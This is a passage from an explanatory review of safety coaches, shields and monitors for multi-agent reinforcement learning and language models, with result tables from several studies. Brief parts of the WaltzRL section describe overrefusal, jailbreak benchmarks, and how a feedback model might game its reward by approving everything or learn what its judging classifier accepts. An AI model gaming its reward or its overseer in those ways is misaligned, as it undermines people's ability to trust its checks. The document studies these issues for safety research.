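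When blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left, three safe joint actions change only one move: (stay, stay), (stay, right) and (left, left). The shield uses (stay, stay) and deducts 1 point from orange. If it had used (left, left), blue would have lost the point instead. So changing as few moves as possible doesn't determine which agent is to blame. It can also produce odd corrections. If the agents propose (right, left), a shield that changes only one move has to turn one agent around so that both walk in the same direction, because the obvious response, stopping both, changes two moves.

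### What the guarantee assumes

If the team starts in the winning region and the shield ensures that every executed joint action keeps it there, the team can never break the rule. This holds from the first training step and for any learning algorithm.

The coach can guarantee safety only if the rule covers the harm that people care about, the coach observes the relevant features correctly, and every agent's action passes through it. Above all, the coarse model has to include everything that can happen in the real environment, though it can be vague and can include outcomes that never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues call such a model conservative.

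The corridor shows how easily a model can fail this test. Suppose there is a wall at each end, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. Blue is in cell 1, orange is in cell 2, and both propose "left". In the model, d stays at −1 and (left, left) isn't on the forbidden list, so the shield allows it. Blue can't move, and orange walks into blue. The shield applied the model correctly, but the model is wrong here because the distance between the agents doesn't show where the wall is.

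A conservative model would assume that either agent might be against a wall. The shield would then have to block (left, left) and (right, right) whenever the agents were next to each other, even in the middle of the corridor, where these moves are safe. Adding the agents' exact positions to the model would let the shield allow these moves, but it would also make the game larger and require more computation.

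### What happened to collisions and rewards

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields on six problems. Four were the grid maps from their penalty experiments, where two agents trained with CQ-learning. Agents earned 100 for reaching their target, and lost 1 for each move and 30 for a collision. The table shows averages over ten independent runs, from evaluations after 1,000 training episodes. In each pair, the first number is without a shield and the second is with a centralised shield.

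| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps | Reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 / 7.03 | 89.53 / 93.85 | 0.40 / 0 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 / 12.08 | 88.96 / 88.44 | 0.20 / 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 / 28.38 | 30.38 / 73.94 | 0.90 / 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 / 11.97 | 84.78 / 88.44 | 0.30 / 0 |

The shield eliminated collisions on every map and raised the reward on three of them. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that unsafe actions may destabilise learning, so removing them can help. The large improvement on the MIT map may partly reflect how unusually badly CQ-learning did there. Independent Q-learning without a shield had no collisions on that map and earned a slightly higher reward (77.33) than CQ-learning with a shield.

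The other two problems were the navigation layouts with four agents trained by MADDPG. A centralised shield wasn't practical here because the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even on the grid maps, the software couldn't build one for more than two. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues instead used several smaller shields, each covering part of the space. Shielded agents never collided during training on either layout. They received about as much reward as unshielded agents on the layout where collisions had been rare, but less on the one where collisions had been common.

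### Which action the learner should learn from

After an intervention, the learning algorithm must credit the result to either the proposed action or the action taken. Orange proposed "left" but the shield made it stay, so the reward it received was for staying.

One option is to credit the executed action. This gives orange accurate information about "stay", which Q-learning can use because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its own policy didn't choose. But the estimate for "left" never changes. On the grid maps, where agents lose a point for each move, the estimates for moves orange has tried can fall below zero early in training while "left" stays at zero, so orange keeps proposing it. The error also spreads to other states, because Q-learning updates an estimate using the highest estimate in the next state, which may belong to an action the shield would block. Restricting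 that maximum to allowed actions prevents this.

The algorithm can instead credit the proposed action, "left", with the reward for staying, which makes the two moves look equally good. This is accurate while the coach is present, because proposing "left" results in staying, but dangerously wrong without the coach. A penalty for the proposed action can separate the two estimates. For example, if both estimates start at 0, staying earns nothing, α is 0.5 and the penalty is 1, updating both actions after one intervention leaves "stay" at 0 and lowers "left" to −0.5. Orange thus learns to avoid the move without a collision.

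The choice matters more for on-policy methods, which assume that the actions they learn from came from the current policy. Suppose orange proposes "left" 90% of the time and "stay" 10% of the time, and the shield turns every "left" into "stay", so orange always stays. An on-policy method that credits the executed action gives "stay" ten times the weight it should have. It could correct for this by multiplying each sample by 0.1, the ratio of the policy's probability of "stay" to its actual frequency. However, this ratio is close to zero when the policy would almost never have chosen the executed action, and the policy then learns very little from that sample. Crediting the proposed action avoids the mismatch, but it trains a policy suited to acting with the coach present.

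*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic, which estimates returns, on the executed action and not only on the unsafe proposal. The single-agent experiments in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggest that whether this helps depends on the kind of correction. Recording the executed action helped when the coach used projection, which adjusts the proposal until it is safe, but hurt when the coach replaced the proposal altogether, probably because a replacement tends to be further from anything the policy would have chosen. Penalizing the learner for corrections worked best overall.

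Penalising blocked actions may still not make the learner safe without a shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) included shields that applied such penalties, but reported that, when run without a shield, the final policies caused more violations than conventionally trained ones.

### Braking before it is too late

Solving the whole game in advance is difficult when there are many robots and they move continuously. The coach can instead use a simulator to check one step at a time. *MAMPS* does this for a team that has already been trained. It calls a state recoverable if every robot could brake as hard as possible from there and stop without hitting anything, so a team that stays in recoverable states can always stop safely.

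At each step, the algorithm simulates what would happen if all the robots followed their learned policies. If the next state isn't recoverable for some of them, it switches those robots to the backup controller, which brakes, and simulates the step again, because braking can endanger another robot. In the paper's example, the middle robot of three brakes to avoid an obstacle. The robot on its right is then on course to hit it and has to brake too, while the robot on the left can carry on. If the search gets stuck, every robot brakes, which is always safe from a recoverable state.

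The simulation has to run long enough for the robots to stop. In the experiments, their top speed was 3, their maximum deceleration was 1 and each time step was 0.025, so stopping took up to 120 steps, the length of the simulation. The proof of safety also assumes that the simulator predicts the robots' movements perfectly.

The coach kept every agent safe in all 500 test episodes. A simpler version, which makes the whole team brake whenever one agent is in danger, was just as safe but reached far fewer goals, often only a tenth as many. With three agents, *MAMPS* reached almost as many goals as the unshielded policy. With four, it fell well behind, probably because the agents got in one another's way more often and had to keep braking. The comparison somewhat favors the unshielded agents, because one that collided on the way still counted as reaching its goal.

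*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation* (Dawood, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea while the robots are learning. Three robots have to keep a formation and move its centre to a target. Each robot has its own coach, which uses model predictive control. The coach plans a short sequence of movements that starts close to the learner's proposal but keeps away from the other two robots and the nearest obstacle. The robot carries out only the first movement before the coach plans again. The learner receives a penalty for deviating from the coach's action.

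In this plan, getting close to another robot adds to a cost that the coach tries to minimise. The method therefore discourages collisions but doesn't strictly forbid them, and the evidence that it prevents them comes from experiments. In 1,000 simulated trials without obstacles, the results were:

| Method | Reached the target | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawood and colleagues' method | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
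| Predictive controller without learning | 13.9% | 0% | 86.1% |
| MASAC | 58% | 8.9% | 33.1% |
| MASAC with the coach | 67.7% | 0% | 32.3% |
| MADDPG | 9.5% | 57.7% | 32.8% |
| MADDPG with the coach | 10.4% | 0% | 89.6% |

MASAC is a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous movement. The coach eliminated collisions for both standard algorithms, but it couldn't make a poor policy good. With MADDPG, almost all the runs that would have ended in a collision timed out instead, probably because the coach kept stopping the robots.

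The coach also sped up training for Dawood and colleagues' own learners. The average formation error fell below half a metre within 1,000 episodes, compared with about 4,000 without the coach. An episode ended whenever a robot collided, so preventing collisions gave the robots more time to explore.

In later tests on real robots, the coached team reached its target from five starting arrangements, twice each, with no collisions. The MASAC team also reached the target every time, but averaged between 0.5 and 2.5 collisions, depending on the arrangement. When the robots started face to face, the coached team took 46 seconds and the MASAC team took 22. The coached robots turned and moved one after another, whereas the MASAC robots collided and kept going while touching.

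Dawood and colleagues also ran untrained policies on the real robots, and the coach prevented collisions there too. This supports their claim that training on physical robots would be safe, but they didn't do the full training, which they estimate would take about 100 hours. Larger teams had the same problem as in *MAMPS*. In simulation, the trained policy still caused no collisions with more robots, but the share of goals reached fell from 99% with three robots to 70% with eight. The other trials timed out, which they attribute to the coach's caution.

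### Barrier functions

A barrier function provides a more gradual way to keep robots apart. It gives each state s a number h(s), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. The coach then allows only actions that satisfy:

h(s′) − h(s) + αh(s) ≥ 0

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the robots may approach the boundary (it isn't the learning rate). The condition is the same as h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s), so if h starts positive, it can shrink but never become negative.

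For example, let h be the distance between two robots minus a minimum distance of 0.18, and let α be 0.2. If the robots are 0.28 apart, h is 0.1 and must be at least 0.08 after the next step, so they can move at most 0.02 closer. If they move that far, they can move at most 0.016 closer on the following step, and this limit keeps shrinking as they approach the minimum distance. The guarantee holds only if some available action always satisfies the condition.

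Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, use a neural network to correct a team's actions. They first train the agents on the task with MAPPO, a standard team algorithm, and then freeze the policy. A second network learns the barrier function and a correction, and each agent executes its original action plus a multiple of that correction. This second network is a graph network, which represents the agents and their neighbours as connected points and can handle teams of different sizes. During training, it learns to imitate an optimiser that calculates a safe action for each state, so the slower optimiser isn't needed afterwards.

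The network is fast, but it may not satisfy the barrier condition in every state, because training only penalises it for breaking the condition. The extended abstract reports a violation rate of 3.3%, despite claiming that the method consistently achieves zero violations. That rate is still far below the 31.2% for MAPPO alone, and the agents covered almost as many of their targets, 82.9% compared with 84.8%. MACPO, which limits the safety cost during learning instead of correcting actions, had a lower violation rate of 2.3% but covered only 72.7% of the targets. It is unclear what the violation rate measures, because the paper defines it as one minus the share of targets covered, which doesn't match the reported numbers.

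The method also doesn't prevent unsafe exploration while the agents learn the task, because the correction is only added afterwards. Deng and colleagues freeze the policy so that the second network doesn't have to adapt to agents whose behaviour is changing, but this also prevents the agents from learning from the corrections. If the original policy keeps proposing unsafe actions, the coach has to keep intervening, and Deng and colleagues warn that the agents could deadlock in places such as narrow passages.

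## Training the coach as a second learner

The corridor shield needs a safety rule and a model of how distances change, *MAMPS* needs an accurate simulator, and Deng and colleagues' network needs an optimiser to imitate. These are often unavailable. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues point out that shields usually assume knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, which people seldom have in practice. A shield can also be too strict. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), one shield limited movement so severely that trained agents did only slightly better than agents choosing at random.

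Advocates of a learned coach would give it its own objective and let it learn from experience where the learners need help. Such a coach could also change its behaviour as the learners improve. Early in training, blue may need help whenever it meets orange, but once orange reliably walks right, the same help only slows them down. A coach that keeps learning might be able to tell these stages apart, which a coach with fixed rules can't do.

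### A safety agent beside a task agent

*DESTA* (Mguni, Jennings and colleagues, 2021) sets this up as a Markov game between two learners. A task agent pursues the task reward, and a safety agent, which is the coach, can take control at any step. The paper compares the safety agent to the diving reflex, which overrides an animal's normal regulation when the animal runs short of oxygen. Only one of the two agents learns the task, so the results don't show how well the approach works for a team.

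The two agents maximise different sums:

Task agent: E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

Safety agent: E[Σ γᵗ (−L(sₜ, aₜ) − c·Iₜ)]

E is the expected value, aₜ is the executed action, R is the task reward and L is the safety cost. Iₜ is 1 if the safety agent intervenes at step t and 0 otherwise, and c is its penalty for each intervention.

At each step the task agent proposes an action, and the safety agent decides whether to intervene. If it does, a second policy picks the replacement action. That policy is deterministic (it always picks the same action in the same state), so there are no random moves while the safety agent is in control. In the algorithm as written, both decisions depend on the current state and not on the proposed action, so the safety agent has to judge what the task agent tends to do in that state.

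One experiment shows why Mguni and colleagues wanted separate objectives. An agent walks along a corridor to a T-junction and turns into either a safe or an unsafe branch. The goal at the end of the safe branch is worth 50 and the goal at the end of the unsafe branch is worth 100, but each square of the unsafe branch has a 10% chance of causing a safety cost of 100, or 10 on average. If a designer subtracted the safety cost from the reward, an unsafe branch of four squares would still be worth 60 on average, more than the safe branch. The safety agent's objective leaves out the goals, so the larger reward doesn't affect its decision. It also has to learn to act at the junction, before the other agent reaches any dangerous square.

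The other tests compared DESTA with five algorithms, including some designed for safety. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags, and Mguni and colleagues counted drifting too far to either side as a violation. DESTA learned faster, reached a higher score and had the lowest total violation cost over training. However, staying near the middle also helps the craft land, so safety and the task hardly conflict in this test. The Safety Gym experiments, in which simulated robots have to avoid hazards, are more demanding. DESTA had fewer violations and performed the task better than the best competing method, both with a single fixed hazard and with several in a changing layout.

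### The price of an intervention

If interventions were free, the safety agent would have no reason to hand control back, and the task agent might never get to do its job. With a price, the safety agent should intervene only when:

expected harm if the task agent acts − expected harm after the best replacement > c

Suppose, for illustration, that a collision costs 1 and an intervention costs 0.10:

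| Collision risk if the learner acts | Risk after an intervention | Risk removed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | intervene |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | leave the learner alone |

The penalty for intervening therefore determines how much avoidable risk the coach accepts, and that risk can add up. A learner that faces the situation in the second row 50 times has an 87% chance of at least one collision, compared with about 40% if the coach intervenes every time. A lower penalty would prevent more of these collisions but interrupt the learner more often.

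The comparison covers future harm as well as harm from the next step. If one turn at a junction avoids ten later steps that each carry 0.03 of avoidable risk, it removes about 0.3 in total. That is enough to justify an intervention, even though none of those steps alone would be.

Setting the price well, like setting a penalty, requires some idea of the risks. Mguni and colleagues used prices from 0.1 to 5, depending on the environment. A learned coach therefore removes the need for a safety rule, but someone still has to choose the price. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a coach that applies a similar test to a coding agent, letting each action through unless there is good reason to expect an intervention to help, though its aim is to complete tasks rather than prevent harm.

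The effect of penalizing interventions also depends on which agent receives the penalty. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the learner a constant penalty each time the shield steps in and requires it to do its task while keeping the number of interventions below a threshold. This gives the learner a reason to propose safer actions. In DESTA, only the coach is penalized, which makes it more selective but doesn't discourage the task agent from proposing dangerous actions. The task agent also learns from the executed action, so its estimate for a dangerous proposal can stay wrong, like orange's estimate for "left" under the corridor shield.

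### Learning which moves are safe together

A coach for a team has to learn which combinations of moves are dangerous. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis present what they believe is the first multi-agent shield that works without a model of the environment. It doesn't need a safety rule either; the only safety information it uses is whether a joint action caused a violation. The agents cooperate, and each sees the whole state.

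Training the coach could be an ordinary classification problem if there were only one agent. The coach would collect examples of safe and unsafe actions and train a network to tell them apart. But when several agents each choose from their own list of allowed actions, every combination of choices from those lists has to be safe.

Melcer and colleagues train a network for each agent i that gives every action a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1. The agent's list contains the actions that score above 0.5. During training, a formula combines the scores into an estimate F of whether the joint action a is safe:

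F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ))

D is another network, which takes the whole joint action as input. Training pushes F towards 1 for joint actions that turned out to be safe and towards 0.01 for those that caused a violation.

In the corridor, suppose the moves on the best pair of lists for the starting cells (left or stay for blue, stay or right for orange) score 1 and the others score 0. The joint action (stay, left) is a collision, and the lower of its two scores is 0. If D is also 0, F is correctly 0. For (left, left), the lower score is again 0, but this joint action is safe. D can be 1 here, which makes F correct and still keeps "left" off orange's list. Without D, training would raise orange's score for "left" whenever both agents safely moved left, which could allow the collision.

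The formula also keeps F from being lower than the lowest individual score. So if F correctly scores a collision below 0.5, at least one agent's score for its own move must also be below 0.5, and that agent's list leaves the move out. The lists are therefore safe in combination, but only for collisions that F has learned to score below 0.5.

Every agent also always has at least one action it may take, however badly the training goes. Before using an agent's scores, the network divides them by the largest one, so the top action always scores 1. Raw scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.04, for example, become 1, 0.75 and 0.1, and the agent may take either of the first two actions. Melcer and colleagues also discourage D from choosing the agents' actions for them, which it might otherwise do by cutting each list to one action.

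Choosing each agent's move from its own list takes much less computation than scoring every joint action. With ten agents and three moves each, that means 30 scores instead of 59,049.

The experiments used two agents, with ten runs for each task. The agents trained with MAPPO and had no shield, a large penalty for unsafe actions, or the learned shield. In a grid navigation task, agents lost a little reward at every step, and a collision ended the episode. Agents without the shield first learned to crash into each other immediately, because that stopped the losses. The shield learned that crashing was unsafe and forced the agents to find a better strategy. The shielded agents eventually took no unsafe actions and did better at the task than the other two groups.

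The second task came from *Overcooked*, a game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. Collisions only wasted time, and agents without a shield were still colliding late in training. Agents with the penalty failed to learn a useful policy. Shielded agents again reached zero unsafe actions per episode and earned nearly as much reward as unshielded ones. The small shortfall may mean the shield was slightly too restrictive.

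All these tasks have a safe action available in every state, but tasks with momentum may not. The car heading for a cliff too fast to stop, for example, has none. The learned shield treats an action as unsafe only if it causes a violation at that step, so it would have let the car speed up earlier. At the edge, it would still allow at least one action. Melcer and colleagues call such situations deadlock states. They suggest training another network to predict these states and then treating any action that leads to one as unsafe, but they haven't tested this.

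### A feedback model for a language model

Joint training can also produce a coach for a language model. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents WaltzRL, in which a conversation agent answers the user and a feedback agent checks the answer. If the answer is unsafe, or refuses a harmless request, the feedback agent writes advice and the conversation agent revises its answer. Both agents start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and the experiments allow one round of feedback.

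The feedback agent's main incentive is the Dynamic Improvement Reward, which depends on how much the answer improves after the advice. For example, if an acceptable answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, advice that turns an unsafe answer into an acceptable one earns 1, and advice that turns an acceptable answer into a refusal earns −1. Advice that changes nothing earns 0. Because the reward depends on how the conversation agent responds to the advice, the same advice can earn more or less as that agent changes.

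The feedback agent also has to say correctly whether the answer was unsafe or an overrefusal, and it has to use the right format. In the first stage of training, its reward is:

0.65 × improvement × label + 0.25 × label + 0.1 × format

Suppose the label and format terms are 1 when correct and 0 when wrong. The feedback agent then earns a reward of 1.0 if its label is correct and its advice fixes the answer, or 0.35 if the label is correct but the revision is no better. A wrong label earns only 0.1, whatever happens to the answer, so the agent has little to gain from false alarms.

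Mguni and colleagues leave the task out of the safety agent's objective so that the agent can't trade safety for reward. Zhang and colleagues instead reward both agents for giving safe answers without refusing too often, because a coach rewarded only for safety could succeed by making the conversation agent refuse everything.

The table shows the results on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky:

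| System | Unsafe responses on WildJailbreak | Overrefusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Original model with a filter | 16.0% | 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without a feedback agent | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| The same, with a filter | 7.3% | 20.7% |
| Two untrained copies working together | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| Original model with feedback from the correct labels | 10.6% | 28.2% |
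| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 9.9% |

The filter, Llama Guard 4, replaces any response it flags with a refusal, which reduces unsafe responses but increases overrefusals. Feedback based on the correct labels also did worse than WaltzRL, probably because it is only an instruction to avoid unsafe content or overrefusal, with no explanation of what to change.

The third row is the most useful comparison for judging the coach. Training the conversation model alone with the same reward cut overrefusals from 45.3% to 11.9%, and adding the feedback agent reduced them only slightly more. The feedback agent had a larger effect on unsafe responses, which fell from 13.2% to 4.6%.

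These results are for the two agents together, because the feedback agent stays on after training. It gave feedback on 6.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 48.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 43.1% of the OR-Bench prompts. WildGuard, the classifier that supplied the training labels, also judged the final responses, so the agents may partly have learned what WildGuard accepts. Unsafe responses also fell from 40.4% to 6.2% on a set of attacks that the agents hadn't trained on, but WildGuard judged those too.

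### Learning from accidents

The main objection to a learned coach is that it is least accurate at the start of training, when the learners take the most dangerous actions. Without a rule or a model, it can learn to recognise violations only after some have been observed in training.

Suppose blue is immediately to the left of orange in the corridor. Three joint actions always make them collide, and this can happen at five pairs of neighbouring cells. A coach that learned about each pair separately would need 15 collisions to discover all the cases. A coach that recognised that only the distance matters could learn the same thing from three. Good generalisation reduces the number of collisions, but a coach that learns from collisions still needs at least one.

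Mguni and colleagues report that DESTA had a lower total violation cost than the other methods during training in Lunar Lander, even counting the period when the safety agent was still inexperienced. This is a good reason to prefer DESTA in a simulator, but on a physical robot, the remaining violations could still be too many.

The learned shield probably allows most moves at first, because an untrained network tends to give all actions similar scores, and dividing similar scores by the largest leaves most of them above 0.5. The resulting collisions would become its training data. The finding that unsafe actions eventually fell to zero describes the shield after it has learned, so it doesn't address the risk early in training.

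Learning a model first and building the shield from it can still cause violations because, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, collecting data for the model takes exploration. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the data to work out a range of possible transition probabilities, then require the shield to ensure safety in the worst case within that range. This gives a high-confidence guarantee for a single learner in an environment whose probabilities nobody knows beforehand. With little data the range is wide, so the shield has to be restrictive to prevent accidents, and the learner earns less reward. Its return recovers as the number of samples grows, but someone still has to collect those samples safely.

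WaltzRL first trains the coach, called the feedback agent, to label answers correctly, using 10,000 prompts and keeping the conversation agent frozen. Unsafe answers do no harm at this stage because no user receives them. A team of robots could have a similar first stage in a simulator, but the simulator would have to produce realistic accidents, and designers want a learned coach partly because they lack such a simulator.

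### Two learners that keep changing

Under joint training, each learner's environment also changes whenever the other learner does. Suppose the coach becomes good at stopping blue just before it hits orange. Blue may then approach faster, since it no longer experiences the crashes that would make it slow down. The coach then has to deal with approaches it has never seen, and its new interventions change what blue learns next.

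Mguni and colleagues prove convergence for the case where the task agent's policy is fixed. The safety agent then faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem, and a version of Q-learning converges to the correct values. They show that each update multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of value estimates by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, estimates that start 10 apart are at most 9 apart after one update and 8.1 after two, so they all approach the same answer. They also prove that with linear approximation, the final error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error possible with that approximation, or about seven times for γ = 0.99.

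These proofs assume that the process generating the data is stationary, which isn't true while the task agent is learning. The case for training both agents at once therefore rests on the experiments, which mostly used neural networks. Mguni and colleagues report that learning the intervention rule and the value estimates together was unstable. Their final system has one policy for the task and another for the replacement actions. A third policy, which replaced the direct comparison of values, learns from experience when to intervene.

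The learned shield also caused numerical errors in MAPPO's training. MAPPO kept increasing the probability of one action, until that action was sometimes around 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next one. If the shield then learned that the action was unsafe and blocked it, the agent had to choose an action with a probability near zero. This produced an enormous update, which caused the errors.

The usual remedy, a bonus for keeping the policy varied, doesn't fully solve this, because a policy can divide its probability between two actions and the shield can block both. Melcer and colleagues instead stop updates from widening the gap between an action's score and the lowest score once that gap reaches 20, which limits the ratio of the two actions' probabilities to about 485 million. They also train the scores of blocked actions to match the score of the worst allowed action. With these changes,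 training was stable enough for the same settings to work in both the grid and the kitchen. The changes limit the damage when the shield revises its lists, but they don't restore the convergence guarantee that holds for a fixed shield.

The problem is milder in WaltzRL because the feedback agent learns to label answers before joint training begins. But as the conversation agent improves, fewer of its answers need correction, and a feedback agent rewarded separately for correct labels could do well by approving almost everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop that separate reward in the second stage, though the feedback agent must still label an answer correctly to receive any reward for improving it.

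Without the second stage, unsafe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 4.6% to 11.7% and overrefusals on OR-Bench rose from 9.9% to 35.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for training the two agents together. But removing the second stage also removes all of the conversation agent's training, so the comparison doesn't test whether the agents must learn at the same time or could learn as well by taking turns. The feedback agent also learned to advise only one partner, and Zhang and colleagues leave training one that can advise models it hasn't trained with to future work.

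## Using a language model as the coach

A shield needs a rule written in logic, a penalty needs a number, and a learned coach needs accidents to learn from, but people often have only a sentence, such as "stay out of the blue zone". Supporters of language-model coaches argue that the sentence can be enough. A language model has learned much about hazards from text, so it may recognise a dangerous situation from a description before any learner has crashed. When the rule changes, someone can edit the sentence instead of programming a new safety cost.

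Using a language model as the coach could save designers a lot of work. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the traffic rule "keep left unless overtaking". To turn this rule into a safety cost by hand, a designer has to define overtaking in terms of positions and speeds, decide when it starts and ends, and choose a cost for each breach. The designer also has to write another version for countries where people drive on the right, and do more programming each time the rule is amended.

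Language models can also take control of the agents, score their moves or write their reward functions. Researchers have tried all three, though often to improve performance rather than safety.

### From a sentence to a safety cost

Wang and colleagues' method, SMALL, derives the safety cost from text. A language model first condenses the written rule into one plain sentence. For example, it turns a long request to reach the targets without colliding and keep away from "those circles" into an instruction to avoid collisions and the blue hazard zone.

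A second model, called an encoder, converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Rules with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. To improve the encoder, Wang and colleagues train it on sets of three rules: an original, a close paraphrase and an unrelated rule. The training loss for each set is:

loss = max(0, margin + distance to the paraphrase − distance to the unrelated rule)

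Suppose the margin is 0.2, and the original is 0.3 from the paraphrase and 0.4 from the unrelated rule. The loss is 0.1, so training moves the paraphrase closer to the original or the unrelated rule further away. The loss is zero once the unrelated rule is at least 0.2 further from the original than the paraphrase is.

The agents' observations also have to become text. A hand-written program describes what matters to each agent, such as a hazard zone 3 metres to the north and a vase 1 metre to the east, and the encoder embeds the description. Comparing this embedding with the rule's gives a relevance score. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, also reads the rule and the description and decides whether the agent is breaking the rule. The predicted cost for that agent is:

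cost = v × max(0, relevance)

Here v is 1 if the model finds a violation and 0 if it doesn't. An agent inside the hazard zone with a relevance score of 0.7 has a cost of 0.7. An agent just outside may score equally high, because its description also mentions the zone, but v is 0, so its cost is 0.

The learners then maximise the task reward minus a multiplier times the predicted cost. They train with MAPPO or with HAPPO, a related algorithm for teams whose members differ. The environment separately counts violations, but Wang and colleagues use this count only to evaluate the agents.

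### How well the predicted cost works

Wang and colleagues tested SMALL on LaMaSafe, a benchmark they built that has three kinds of task. On a grid, two agents look for balls while avoiding lava, water or grass, depending on the rule. In a continuous 3D world, simulated robots move towards changing targets without touching hazards, vases or each other. On a motorway, five learning cars share the road with five scripted ones and must follow four rules from the UK Highway Code.

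Compared with the baselines, ordinary MAPPO and HAPPO, SMALL reduced violations on all three kinds of task and earned a similar task reward, although its reward was sometimes 10–15% lower on the motorway. The table shows the results for two walking Ant robots on the easiest 3D map, averaged over three training runs. The altered versions show what each part of the method contributes.

| Version | Task reward | Violation cost |
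|---|---|---|
| HAPPO alone | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| With random numbers as the rule's embedding | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| Without the extra encoder training | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| With raw observations instead of descriptions | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| With relevance alone as the cost | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL reduced the violation cost by 74% and the reward by 7%. Replacing the rule's embedding with random numbers raised the violation cost above that of HAPPO alone, so the improvement depended on the rule's content. Using relevance alone as the cost made the agents so cautious that they lost more than half their reward, probably because it penalised them for being near a hazard as well as for touching it. The last row of the table is hard to interpret. It sounds like another version that Wang and colleagues describe, which drops the violation-checking model and relies on the encoder, but it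 earned a reward of 12.5 with a violation cost of 10.8.

The baselines make SMALL look better than a stricter comparison might. The baseline agents received the rule's embedding as an input, but nothing in their reward encouraged them to obey it. The experiments therefore show that the predicted cost contains useful information about violations. Showing that it can replace a hand-coded cost would require comparing SMALL with agents trained on the true cost.

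SMALL also shifts some of the manual work to writing the program that describes the observations. Wang and colleagues call this program brittle because a new sensor or data format can break it. If the program leaves a hazard out of the description, that hazard can't affect the predicted cost, even if the rule clearly mentions it. Most of the rules in LaMaSafe concern one or two agents, so it is unclear how well the method would handle a rule for a whole team, such as a limit on a shared resource.

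Wang and colleagues say plainly that SMALL gives no formal safety guarantee. The trained agents still broke the rules, only less often.

### Letting a model take the controls

A language model can also coach through the action channel. In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (Siedler and Gemp, 2025), a language model steers three simulated firefighting aircraft on a burning island. The aircraft fly at constant speed, collect water from the sea and drop it on trees. Each receives images of the ground below from a small camera, along with the position of the nearest tree and whether it is burning.

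Two kinds of controller gave the orders. The rule-based controller filled in a template with the positions of the aircraft and the fires, and always told the aircraft to go to the closest fire. The free-text controller prompted a language model to imitate a human commander and write a strategy for putting out all the fires. In both cases, a language model called the mediator turned the orders into a target location for each aircraft. Automatic steering then replaced the learner's actions until each aircraft reached its target.

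A new intervention could begin every 200 steps, and each one usually controlled an aircraft for about 120 of them. Siedler and Gemp call this guidance sparse, but it means that the coach was flying for about 60% of the time. The table gives averages over ten training runs with two language models from 2024:

| Controller | Mediator | Total reward per episode | Reward for extinguishing trees | Hours per run |
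|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 238 | 1.2 | 2.65 |
| Rule-based | Pharia-1 7B | 438 | 13.8 | 2.96 |
| Free-text | Pharia-1 7B | 372 | 5.9 | 3.99 |
| Rule-based | Llama 3.1 8B | 376 | 15.8 | 3.13 |
| Free-text | Llama 3.1 8B | 331 | 6.7 | 5.72 |

Teams did better with either controller than with no coach, but the rule-based controller's fixed order worked better than the strategies the language model wrote. With either mediator, the rule-based teams earned more than twice as much reward for extinguishing trees. The paper's conclusion describes the language-model guidance as surpassing a rule-based baseline, which doesn't match these scores. The rule-based controller also had a larger advantage over no coach in teams of up to six aircraft. So the mediator was useful for passing on a good instruction, but a small model was worse than the fixed rule at producing one.

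These gains measure firefighting rather than safety. Siedler and Gemp raised the maximum reward for extinguishing a tree from 5 to 1,000. They removed the usual penalty of 50 for letting the fire get close to the village but kept a penalty of 100 for flying out of bounds. A team could therefore score highly by putting out distant trees while the village was in danger.

Another weakness is how the agents learned from the coach's actions. The training algorithm, PPO, is on-policy, but it treated the coach's actions as if the learners had chosen them. A shield's replacement actions can cause the same mismatch. In this study, the mismatch affected more than half of the data, and Siedler and Gemp did not correct for it.

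### Scoring each move

A coach that only scores moves during training doesn't have to respond as fast as the agents act once they are deployed. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with letting the language model drive. Only one car learned, and the other vehicles were scripted, so the study tests a language model's judgement more than its ability to coach a team.

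The first arm used reinforcement learning alone. In the second, a language model received the car's speed and the time to collision in three lanes, and picked an action at every step. In the third, the model scored each transition (the situation before an action, the action and the situation after it) from 0 to 10 during training. The learner received that score, scaled to between 0 and 1, on top of its normal reward. After training, it drove without the model.

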